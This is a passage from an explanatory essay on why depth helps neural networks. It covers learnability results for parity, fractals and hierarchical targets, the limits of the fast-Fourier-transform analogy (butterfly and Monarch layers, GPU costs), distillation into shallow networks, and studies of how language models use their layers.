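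Training then only has to set the output weights. With suitable biases and a number of neurons that grows like d⁴, one exact gradient step is enough. If the weights start out Gaussian, the same kind of network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. So a shallow network can learn the full parity, but only from suitable starting weights.

### When shallow networks do no better than chance

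A small shallow network can represent parity, but training usually fails to find it. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) studied the case where no small shallow network can represent the function. They used fractals, the simplest of which is the Cantor set. To construct it, they start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Half of the examples lie in the 2^n remaining pieces and are labeled 1, and the other half lie in the gaps and are labeled −1.

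A deep network can fold the pieces onto one another, as in the sawtooth construction, and needs only a few neurons for each round. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many to classify every point correctly. But it may still classify most of the examples correctly, depending on which gaps they come from. Let p_j be the share of negative examples that lie in gaps from round j. A network that represents only the first j rounds has accuracy

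P(j) = 1/2 + (p₁ + … + p_j)/2.

If the negative examples are spread evenly over five rounds, a network that represents two rounds is right 70% of the time. If they all lie in gaps from the last round, the same network is right 50% of the time.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that, at a random start, no component of the gradient is likely to exceed 5(P(j) − 1/2), where j grows like the logarithm of the number of neurons. The pieces left after j rounds have a total length of (2/3)^j, so the kinks of a random network probably all miss them. The network is then linear on each piece. Within a piece, the positive and negative examples from finer rounds are spaced so evenly that their effects on the gradient cancel. If all the negative examples come from the finest gaps, the gradient is zero, even for a deep network that could represent the whole set.

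The theorem applies only to extremely fine fractals. For a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 90% guarantee, j must be at least 36. The pieces are then shorter than 10^(−17), less than the spacing between standard 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

The experiments, however, show the same effect with only five rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, a wide enough network with four hidden layers reached almost zero error, and deeper networks made better use of their parameters than shallower ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as more of the negative examples were placed in the finer gaps. For the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the distribution over rounds made no apparent difference to wide networks, perhaps because five rounds produce fewer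 pieces than in the Cantor set.

One conjecture is that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can't do noticeably better than chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a version for ordinary gradient descent, where "shallow" means two hidden layers. In outline, the gradient for each weight is the average of the target times a function that varies slowly with the input, and a wide enough shallow network can approximate that function. If no shallow network correlates with the target, these averages are all close to zero and the weights hardly change.

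The result applies to Telgarsky's sawtooth, whose rapid ups and downs cancel when averaged against any slowly varying function. Gradient descent therefore can't train a deep network to learn the sawtooth, even one that can represent it exactly. The theorem is weaker for functions of many inputs, because its definition of a shallow network includes networks whose width is exponential in the number of inputs. It also leaves open whether training can learn Safran's functions, since under his bound the shallower networks could still remove up to half of the squared error.

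Doing better than chance with a shallow network is necessary in these results but, as parity shows, not sufficient.

### Targets with a signal at every level

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the network is also trained on intermediate results. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used groups of k pictures, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The task was to compute the parity of the k slopes. Training on the parity alone made no visible progress for larger k, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each picture, 2,500 steps were enough.

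*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) supports this approach with a general theorem. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), it proves that deep networks can learn hierarchical functions if the training algorithm receives the correct intermediate results.

Most training data contain only final answers, but some targets contain their own intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied sums such as

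x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

where every x is 1 or −1. They trained the same five-layer ReLU network on this sum and on its last term alone, with 30 input bits in both cases. The network learned the whole sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product, although the product is part of the sum.

During training on the sum, the network learned the terms from shortest to longest. Once it can compute x₁x₂, it can find the next term by multiplying that product by one of the 28 remaining inputs. Without the shorter terms, it would have to find the ten-bit product by picking the right subset of inputs out of 30,045,015. The proof of the general result uses a special network and trains it one layer and one neuron at a time.

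A staircase like this adds one factor at each step, so a product of d inputs takes d steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, used targets in which the products double in length at each level. For eight inputs, one such target is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ].

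The coefficients give each level an equal share of the mean square. The learner builds the function without information about how the inputs pair up.

1. The first layer forms all products of two inputs and tests each one against the target. Only the products that occur in the target correlate with it, and the layer keeps those.
2. The next layer combines the products it has received with one another and with the inputs, and again keeps those that occur in the target. This gives the products of four inputs.
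3. Later layers repeat the process until one of them finds the product of all the inputs.

For 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, and each layer tests about 2.1 million combinations. Searching all subsets would mean testing 2^1,024. Ren and colleagues prove that a network of logarithmic depth learns any such target in polynomial time, but their guarantee assumes far more examples than needed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number for each layer grows like d^10, where d is the number of inputs, which is more than 10^30 for 1,024 inputs. The smallest coefficient in that target is 0.014, and directly measuring the correlation of every candidate would take only about a million examples.

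They also prove that networks of constant depth and polynomial width with smooth activation functions and bounded weights can't approximate these targets. Such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree is much smaller than √d. At least a third of the target's mean square comes from products of √d or more inputs, and a polynomial of lower degree captures none of that part. For large enough d, the network's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 1/4, compared with an error of 1 for always returning 0.

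Both conditions are essential. As Shoshani and Shamir note, k + 1 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer can compute the parity of k bits. Computing all the products in the target with 1,024 inputs this way takes 11,263 neurons, so a fairly small shallow network can represent the target exactly. Neurons with a smooth activation function such as softplus can approximate ReLU neurons if the weights are large enough.

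The bound on the weights is also very strict. With one hidden layer, the weight matrix can lengthen a vector only by a factor of less than d^(1/512). For that factor to reach 2, d would have to exceed 2^512, so the proof does not apply to networks of practical size.

Ren and colleagues train the deep network with layerwise coordinate descent rather than ordinary gradient descent. This method trains one layer at a time and, within a layer, one weight at a time. It compares each layer's own output directly with the target and sets very small weights to zero before moving on. The layers also receive precomputed products of their inputs. Ren and colleagues then convert the trained network into a standard one with cosine activations, in which one neuron multiplies two numbers u and v, each 1 or −1, by computing cos(π − π(u + v)/2). They leave open whether the same gap appears when gradient descent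 trains all the layers of a more standard network together.

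## Where does the comparison with the fast Fourier transform break down?

Lin and colleagues use the FFT to show that flattening even a linear network can increase the number of connections it needs. Trained networks differ from the FFT in wiring, weights and purpose, and each difference limits what the FFT can explain about them.

### Sparse factors and dense layers

The FFT has few synapses because each of its neurons has only two inputs. In a fully connected network, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. If such a network is linear and consists of L matrices of size n × n, it has Ln² synapses. Flattening it into the product of those matrices leaves only n² synapses, which is L times fewer.

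When there are activation functions between the layers, the layers can't be combined by multiplying their matrices, so this count doesn't determine the cost of flattening. Many successful networks are also sparse. In a convolutional network, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below. Ten such layers without activation functions, each with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, have a total of 90 synapses per pixel. Their product is a single layer with patches of 21 × 21 pixels, which has 441 synapses per pixel, so the flattening cost is 441/90 = 4.9.

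For a one-dimensional signal such as sound, ten layers that each look at three neighbouring samples have 30 synapses per sample, while the flattened layer has only 21. Depth can reduce the number of synapses if each neuron combines two samples and the distance between them doubles from layer to layer, a design known as dilated convolution. With distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, log₂ n layers connect every output to all n samples, if the signal wraps around at the ends. These layers have 2n log₂ n synapses, exactly as many as the FFT, while the flattened layer has n². Ordinary networks for images and sound can therefore have wiring as sparse as the FFT's, but fully connected layers don't.

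### Connections, stored numbers and operations

The "number of parameters" can mean the number of connections, of stored numbers or of arithmetic operations. In a dense layer with independent weights, all three are n². The Fourier matrix also has n² entries, but a short program can generate them all from n. Factoring the matrix reduces the number of operations but doesn't shorten its description. Lin and colleagues start by asking how a network with millions of weights can replace a table with 256^1,000,000 entries. That question is about description length, so the FFT doesn't help answer it.

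"Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?" points out that symmetry can reduce computation as well as the number of parameters. A linear map that treats every position in a signal alike is a convolution, and with the FFT it takes about n log₂ n multiplications instead of n². If the signal and the filter each have 1,024 samples, the convolution has 1,048,576 connections but only 1,024 different weights. To compute it quickly, a program transforms the signal, multiplies each frequency by one number and transforms the result back, which takes 5,120 + 1,024 + 5,120 = 11,264 complex multiplications. Weight sharing had already reduced the number of parameters to 1,024, and the FFT doesn't reduce it further.

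The fast Fourier transform doesn't reduce the number of multiplications for short filters. A filter with nine weights, as in many image networks, takes 9,216 multiplications when applied directly to 1,024 values.

A network can, however, keep the FFT's wiring and learn the weights. For n = 1,024, such a butterfly layer has 20,480 weights instead of 1,048,576, so it needs fewer connections, stored numbers and operations. But it can represent only a small set of matrices, since most matrices need n² connections at any depth. Experiments are needed to find out whether the matrices that networks need are close to this set.

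### A factorisation without a history

The FFT is derived from the algebra of roots of unity and assumes nothing about the signal, so it takes the same number of steps for a symphony as for random noise. The argument for depth from data, however, is that a chain of steps produced the input and that the layers of a network undo those steps. The FFT shows that a map can have a factorisation that needs few operations, which is not evidence for or against that argument.

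One can construct a chain for the FFT to undo. A butterfly outputs a = E + ω^k O and b = E − ω^k O, and another butterfly recovers E = (a + b)/2 and O = (a − b)/(2ω^k) from them. Applying these inverses in reverse order builds a signal from its frequencies in log₂ n sparse steps, and the FFT undoes those steps one at a time. But a violin doesn't produce sound this way. The steps also lose no information, so every layer must hold n numbers, whereas undoing the chain in the cosmological example reduces 10^12 readings to about ten parameters.

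A binary tree that merges 1,024 inputs into one output has 512 neurons in its first layer, 256 in its second and so on, with 2,046 synapses in total. The FFT keeps 1,024 neurons in every layer and connects every input to every output, using 20,480 synapses. If the tree is linear, flattening it leaves one weighted sum with 1,024 synapses, about half the original number. A tree with one output can't share intermediate results between outputs, so if flattening it makes the network much larger, its nonlinear neurons must be the reason.

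The butterfly wiring is still useful for much more than Fourier transforms. *Kaleidoscope* (Dao, Sohoni and colleagues, 2021) proves that products of butterfly matrices and their transposes can represent any linear map that has a fast algorithm. If the algorithm takes s operations and has depth d, the product needs on the order of d·s·log s weights.

1. Write the algorithm as a product of sparse matrices.
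2. Split each sparse matrix into a sum of matrices with at most n non-zero entries each.
3. Write each of these as a reordering of the inputs, two butterfly matrices and a reordering of the outputs. A butterfly matrix times the transpose of another can perform any reordering.

The fixed wiring costs some logarithmic factors, but training no longer has to find the positions of the non-zero weights.

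### A polynomial saving

The FFT's saving is only polynomial, and it doesn't compound when every layer of a nonlinear network uses sparse factors. If each of L dense layers has n² synapses and each sparse replacement has at least n, the network shrinks by at most a factor of n, however large L is. The exponential cost of multiplying n numbers in one hidden layer comes instead from composing nonlinear functions, so the FFT is not evidence for it.

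A polynomial saving can still matter more in practice than an exponential one. Some matrices in the language model Llama-7B are 4,096 × 4,096, and at that size a dense matrix has 171 times as many synapses as the FFT. The exponential gap for products, by contrast, disappears once a network has a second hidden layer.

### Why fewer operations can take more time

Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks. According to *FlashFFTConv*, Nvidia's H100 performs 10^15 operations per second in its tensor cores, units that multiply 16 × 16 matrices, but only 6.7 × 10^13 in its general-purpose units. An FFT with blocks of size 2 can't make good use of the tensor cores. The table shows the estimated time for the arithmetic alone, assuming n = 4,096 and every unit running at full speed.

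| Factors | Block size | Synapses | Units | Time relative to three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | tensor cores | 85 |
| 2 | 64 | 524,288 | tensor cores | 2.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 196,608 | tensor cores | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 98,304 | general-purpose | 7.5 |

The twelve-factor version does half as much arithmetic as the three-factor version but takes more than seven times as long.

More depth means more time spent moving data. In *FlashFFTConv*'s cost model, each factor adds one term for arithmetic, which grows with the block size, and one for moving its results through memory. Using more factors reduces the arithmetic until the blocks become too small for the tensor cores, but it always adds data movement. The program therefore uses two factors for sequences of up to about 4,000 samples, three for 8,000 to 32,000 and four for a million or more. A textbook FFT of four million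 samples has 22 factors. The table gives measured times for a whole convolution on one H100, compared with the standard FFT method in the PyTorch library.

| Sequence length | Factors | PyTorch (ms) | *FlashFFTConv* (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 6.5 |
| 32,000 | 3 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 million | 4 | 10,128 | 7,587 | 1.3 |

At the shortest of these lengths, a version that keeps intermediate results on the chip but doesn't use the tensor cores takes 0.67 ms. So avoiding data movement makes the convolution 2.3 times as fast, and the dense blocks add another factor of 2.8.

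Learned layers with irregular sparsity fare worse, because the processor also has to read the position of every non-zero weight. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fit such weights to the one sparse pattern that tensor cores support, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights. That pattern removes only half of the weights in a matrix, while a butterfly factor for n = 4,096 keeps only two of every 4,096.

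Dao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Monarch*, therefore gave up most of the FFT's depth. A Monarch matrix is a product of two factors with a fixed reordering between them. Each factor has √n dense blocks along its diagonal, each of size √n × √n. The wiring is that of an FFT with one hidden layer, but the weights can be learned. Every butterfly matrix is also a Monarch matrix, because the first half of its factors can be multiplied into one Monarch factor and the second half into the other. For n = 4,096, a Monarch matrix has 524,288 weights, 5.3 times as many as a butterfly matrix, but a graphics processor can multiply its blocks efficiently. *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025) notes that later work has mostly kept to two factors, although the definition allows any number.

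Replacing a layer's weight matrix with even two factors can make the layer slower. *Memory-Efficient Acceleration of Block Low-Rank Foundation Models on Resource Constrained GPUs* (Abillama, Lee and colleagues, 2025) timed the layers of Llama-7B on an Nvidia A40. A more general kind of Monarch layer with half the weights took 1.14 to 1.68 times as long as the dense layer when processing many tokens (pieces of text) at once. The Monarch version of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has a hidden layer of 16,384 neurons, and the program writes and rereads each neuron's value twice. By the paper's formulas, processing 1,024 tokens takes half the arithmetic of the dense layer but moves 168 megabytes to and from memory instead of 50.

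When the model generates one token at a time, most of the data moved is weights, so halving the weights nearly doubles the speed. To process many tokens at once, Abillama and colleagues had to write custom programs that avoid some of the data transfers. These programs ran compressed models up to 3.76 times as fast as dense ones.

### Butterfly layers inside networks

Despite these obstacles, butterfly layers have worked well in several small networks. In *Butterfly-Net*, Li, Cheng and Lu (2020) built a convolutional network whose channels correspond to frequency bands, with each channel connected to only a few others. For K frequencies and N samples, the number of weights grows like K log N, compared with K² log N when every channel connects to every other. The extra connections hardly improved accuracy after training. Networks initialized with the butterfly algorithm's weights also did better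 than those initialized randomly. However, the tasks suited this design, since they included computing Fourier transforms and the energy in Poisson's equation.

In *Kaleidoscope*, Dao and colleagues tested butterfly layers on more varied tasks.

- Speech recognisers often convert recordings into features by a series of hand-designed steps, including an FFT. A learned butterfly layer replaced most of these steps, and the error rate for speech sounds rose only from 14.2% to 14.6%.
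- In a translation network, butterfly layers reduced the number of weights from 39 to 30 million and increased the speed on a single processor thread by 29%, from 80.2 to 103.4 tokens per second. The translation score fell from 35.2 to 34.2.
- In another test, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way. A convolutional network classified 73.7% of the images correctly on its own, 84.4% with a dense layer in front and 93.6% with a butterfly layer in front. It reached 94.9% on the unshuffled images.

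The shuffling result doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring. Stanford DAWN's *Butterflies Are All You Need* explains that the butterfly layer also had constraints that pushed it towards reorderings and an extra objective that rewarded smooth pictures, and that these techniques don't apply to a general dense layer.

In *Sparse Linear Networks with a Fixed Butterfly Structure*, Ailon, Leibovitch and Nair (2021) replaced one dense layer near the output of several image and language networks with a butterfly that reduces the n inputs to about log₂ n numbers, a small dense matrix that transforms those numbers, and a reversed butterfly that expands the result. Accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes improved.

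Much of this saving comes from low rank. When the butterfly version replaces a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, it passes all information through 12 numbers, so its matrix has rank at most 12. The dense layer has 16.8 million weights. An ordinary factorisation of rank 12 needs only 98,304, and the butterfly version needs about 74,000. The experiments therefore show mainly that the original layer was far larger than necessary. Ailon and colleagues leave open whether replacing several layers would reduce accuracy.

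Butterflies also appear in large language models. To store a model's numbers with fewer bits, engineers often mix them first with a Walsh–Hadamard transform, which spreads out unusually large values. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) replaced this transform with random butterfly matrices, which were fixed rather than learned, and found comparable performance. The pattern of connections therefore seems to matter more than the exact transform.

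*ButterflyMoE* (2026) uses learned butterfly rotations in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. All experts share one matrix, and each expert has its own rotations of the inputs and outputs. At width 4,096, an expert's two rotations have 49,152 angles in total, while a separate matrix for that expert would have 16.8 million weights.

### Larger models with two-factor layers

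Monarch layers provide the best evidence on whole networks because they can replace most of the dense matrices. The table compares dense networks with versions that Dao and colleagues trained with Monarch layers. Quality means accuracy on ImageNet photographs for the image classifiers and perplexity (lower is better) for the language model GPT-2.

| Network | Weights, dense | Weights, Monarch | Quality, dense | Quality, Monarch | Training speedup |
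|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 86.6M | 33.0M | 78.5% | 78.9% | 2.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 (images) | 59.9M | 20.9M | 77.7% | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 72M | 20.6 | 20.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 165M | 20.9 | 20.3 | 2.0 |

The language results come from a fairly small collection of text, on which the dense medium model did worse than the dense small one. The medium model was probably too large for the data, in which case removing weights can help. On a larger collection, the researchers used Monarch layers for the first 90% of training, then flattened them into dense layers by multiplying the factors together, and trained those for the rest. This matched the dense model's perplexity in half the time.

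These networks are also much less sparse than the FFT. Dao and colleagues typically used two to four blocks per factor, rather than √n. With four blocks, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 8.4 million weights, half as many as a dense one, and 256 paths connect each input to each output, compared with exactly one in the FFT.

Replacing the dense layers of a large trained model with products of sparse matrices can greatly reduce its accuracy, because dense training does not push the weight matrices toward such products. Abillama and colleagues cite results by Changwoo Lee and co-authors for Llama-7B compressed to half its size. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell from 66.1% to 49.8% with Monarch layers, which are products of sparse matrices, and to 48.4% with ordinary low-rank layers.

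In *Monarch-Muon* (October 2026), Miasnikov, Kabirov and colleagues trained language models with Monarch layers from the start. They used Muon, a training method that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is again better.

| Layers | Weights, standard model | Loss | Weights, mixture of experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 257M | 2.99 | 1,029M | 2.65 |
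| Monarch, two blocks | 224M | 3.06 | 767M | 2.68 |
| Monarch, four blocks | 164M | 3.14 | 436M | 2.75 |

Each reduction in size raised the loss, though only slightly in the mixture of experts. These results don't include dense models of the same reduced sizes, so they don't show whether Monarch layers use their weights better than narrower dense layers would.

The effect on speed depended on model size. With four blocks, a training step took 13% longer than with dense layers in the 257-million-weight model, but 45% less time in a model whose dense version has 6.9 billion weights. Almost three quarters of the time saved in the larger model came from Muon's calculations, which are slow for large matrices. The rest of the step became only 21% shorter. When trained with AdamW, an older method whose updates need less computation, the larger dense model took just 5% more time per step than the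 Monarch model trained with Muon. Miasnikov and colleagues measured only speed and memory for the larger model, so the effect on its loss is unknown.

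## Do trained networks use their depth in this way?

In theory, depth saves neurons when each layer builds on the results of the previous layer. Trained networks with many layers often do better than networks with few, but this alone doesn't show that their layers work that way. Extra layers might also help by making training easier, or by repeatedly applying small corrections to the same answer.

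### Shallow students of deep teachers

Lin and colleagues themselves cite evidence that deeper is not always better. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones. They first trained a deep "teacher" network on labelled examples, then trained a shallow "student" network to reproduce the teacher's scores for every possible label. The table gives error rates for recognising speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard collection of recordings.

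| Network | Hidden layers | Learned from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons | 1 | labels | 23.1% |
| 400,000 neurons | 1 | labels | 23.6% |
| 3 × 2,000 neurons | 3 | labels | 21.9% |
| Convolutional | 4 | labels | 19.5% |
| Average of nine convolutional networks | 4 | labels | 18.5% |
| 8,000 neurons | 1 | the nine networks | 21.6% |
| 400,000 neurons | 1 | the nine networks | 20.0% |

Giving the shallow network fifty times as many neurons didn't help when it was trained on labels alone. But after training on the teacher's scores, a shallow network with 8,000 neurons in one layer did slightly better than a network with 6,000 neurons across three layers. So a small shallow network can reach that accuracy, even though training on labels didn't produce one. Ba and Caruana conclude that "depth may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

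They put both networks at about 12 million weights, but the student's layer sizes give different figures. The student has 250 linear units between its 1,845 inputs and its neurons to speed up training. With these units, it has 3.9 million weights. Merging them into the next layer gives a true single hidden layer, but replaces two small matrices with one large low-rank matrix and raises the total to 16.2 million.

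The student isn't a flattened version of its teacher either, because it did not reach the teacher's 18.5%. Ba and Caruana attribute the gap to a shortage of unlabelled recordings, which forced them to reuse the training examples.

Lin and colleagues cite the work for image classification, where the evidence is weaker. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best student of a single teacher had an error rate of 15.1%, compared with the teacher's 12.0%. This student had a convolutional layer before its large hidden layer, and about 70 million weights. Ba and Caruana report 35,000 weights for the teacher, which is too few, since its last hidden layer alone needs at least 128,000. A later paper gives 2.1 million.

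### Imitation fails without several convolutional layers

That later paper, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), which Caruana co-authored, repeated the image experiment. The teacher, an average of 16 networks, classified 93.8% of the test images correctly. The researchers gave students of different depths the same number of weights and searched automatically for the best training settings for each. The table shows the students' accuracy.

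| Student | 1M weights | 10M weights | 31.6M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

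Each convolutional student also had one fully connected hidden layer. A student with two convolutional layers and a million weights did better than one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million weights. Among the fully connected students, the larger ones did best with two or three hidden layers and worse with more. Depth therefore helped most when the network's connections suited images, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Poggio and colleagues.

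Deep networks outperform shallow ones partly because they are easier to train. Among networks with ten million weights that learned from labels, those with four convolutional layers beat those with one by 7.2 percentage points. Training by imitation reduced the difference to 5.3 points, so about a quarter of it came from the way the shallow network had learned. A better training method might reduce the difference further, so the remaining gap doesn't prove a lower bound on the size of shallow networks.

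### Trained networks have few linear pieces

Telgarsky's argument for depth counts the straight pieces of a ReLU network's output. David Rolnick, who co-wrote the flattening argument, later worked with Boris Hanin on how many pieces ordinary networks have. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), their first paper on this, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), shows that with the usual random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth.

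A neuron produces a kink only where its weighted sum crosses a threshold set by its bias. If the biases are random and spread out, the expected number of crossings is at most a constant times the total distance the weighted sum travels up and down as the input moves along a line. The usual starting weights keep this distance roughly the same from layer to layer, so each neuron adds only a few kinks. In Telgarsky's sawtooth, the distance doubles with every fold, so 20 neurons make 1,024 pieces, whereas with typical starting weights they would make on the order of 20.

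In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and counted the linear regions in planes through the origin and two training images. A network with N neurons started with about N²/2 regions. A single hidden layer of N neurons can produce about that many at most, because N straight lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 parts. During 20 passes through the training data, the number of regions fell slightly and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially.

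Theorems that count pieces remain true, but ordinary training doesn't produce the networks they describe, so an exponential number of pieces can't explain why trained networks work. Composition could still help explain it, because a deep network may place the same number of pieces more usefully than a shallow one.

### Learning data with a known hierarchy

Researchers can test for composition more directly with artificial data whose hierarchy they know. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. The model generates an example as follows.

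1. Choose one of n_c class labels.
2. Replace the label with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from the m strings that stand for that label.
3. Replace each symbol with one of the m strings that stand for it, and continue until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The result has d = s^L symbols, and the task is to recover the label. The rules are random but the same for all examples, and no string stands for two different symbols. The m strings that stand for the same symbol are synonyms.

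With ten labels (n_c = 10), ten symbols at each level, m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, an example has eight symbols and there are 100 million possible examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about n_c·m^L training examples, or 10,000 here, to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. These networks were convolutional, with one hidden layer for each level. Sufficiently deep fully connected networks gave similar results.

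Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even to reduce the error to 70% of the guessing level. This measurement covers only L = 2, where inputs have four symbols.

The formula n_c·m^L comes from comparing a signal with random noise. Let v be the number of symbols at each level, and take s = 2.

1. Synonyms have the same effect on the label, so they have the same correlation with it. A network that detects these correlations can treat synonymous pairs as one symbol, which halves the length of the input. It can then repeat the process.
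2. Each round of random rules weakens the correlation with the label by a factor of about √m. At the bottom, how often a pair occurs differs between classes by a typical fraction √(v/m^(L−1)), which is 0.32 in the example.
3. Among P training examples, each of the mv possible pairs occurs about P/(n_c·m·v) times per class at a given position. Chance changes that number by a typical fraction √(n_c·m·v/P).
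4. The two fractions are equal when P = n_c·m^L. With 10,000 examples, each pair occurs about ten times per class, and both fractions are 0.32.

Cagnetta and colleagues also replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed. Layers after the first became insensitive to these replacements with the same number of training examples that the networks needed to learn the task. These networks therefore compose features as they do in the theory.

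Depth alone wasn't enough for this. Deep networks trained in a way that hardly changes their hidden layers needed exponentially more examples as the input length grew, even if their wiring matched the hierarchy. The low-level strings must also correlate with the label, much as the staircase functions need a signal at every level. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* describes the gap between deep and shallow networks on this model as a conjecture, based on experiments and heuristic arguments. The gap is in the number of training examples, so it isn't a cost of flattening.

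The pattern of connections matters here as well. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) trained several kinds of network on data from the model, including some with four levels. Convolutional networks whose patches matched the hierarchy improved faster than transformers.

### What the later layers of a language model do

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds its output to them. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network with one hidden layer processes each token separately. Below, depth means the number of transformer layers. Because each layer only adds to a running total, it can either build on earlier results or make a small correction.

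Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in the language model Llama 3.1 70B and measured how the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those outputs considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half. Second-half layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but hardly at all for predicting the tokens after it. The researchers conclude that the first half combines information and the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. Most of these measurements used only ten arithmetic word problems.

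*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process as "Guess-then-Refine". In the models studied, early layers favour common tokens, and later layers replace these with tokens that fit the context.

Csordás and colleagues also compared two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. They trained linear maps to predict the larger model's state after each layer from the smaller model's state. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is evidence against the extra layers doing new kinds of computation, but both models could still be composing features in the same order.

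Experiments that remove or reorder layers also suggest that many layers don't depend closely on the ones just before them. Csordás and colleagues recount that Andrey Gromov and co-authors removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a broad test of knowledge, but a larger effect on mathematics. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the flattening argument, found with Vedang Lad and Wes Gurnee that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and the end.

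Such changes break the FFT. Swapping the two factors of the four-point transform makes the first output 2x₀ instead of x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If layers carry out successive steps of reasoning, problems that need more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the influential layers for mathematics problems of different difficulty and for questions that require several facts. This average didn't increase with difficulty or the number of facts. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the fraction of layers that do more than minor refinement is about the same in larger models as in smaller ones.

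Other evidence suggests this depends on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers and not the questions.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled task. A short story states two to ten family relationships, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model must work out how two people are related. The answer is always a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate steps.

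In several of the larger models the researchers tested (7 to 14 billion weights), the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The smaller models showed little difference. To see where information moved, they changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original state of one token at one layer. Models generally began passing information between tokens at earlier layers when the chains were longer.

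Training on the task made this pattern clearer. GPT-2 and Pythia models used more layers for longer chains, especially when the researchers trained all the weights. But the models with all weights trained did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, which were longer than any in their training data. Models in which only the attention weights changed spread the work over fewer layers and handled the longer chains without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models with all weights trained had no layers left for the longer chains.

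### Problems that need growing depth

Theoretical work suggests why longer chains might need only a few more layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that transformers whose depth grows like log n for inputs of length n can follow n successive changes to a system with a fixed number of states, such as n shuffles of five cups. One set of layers combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, the next combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. These transformers can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network, by joining short paths into paths twice as long.

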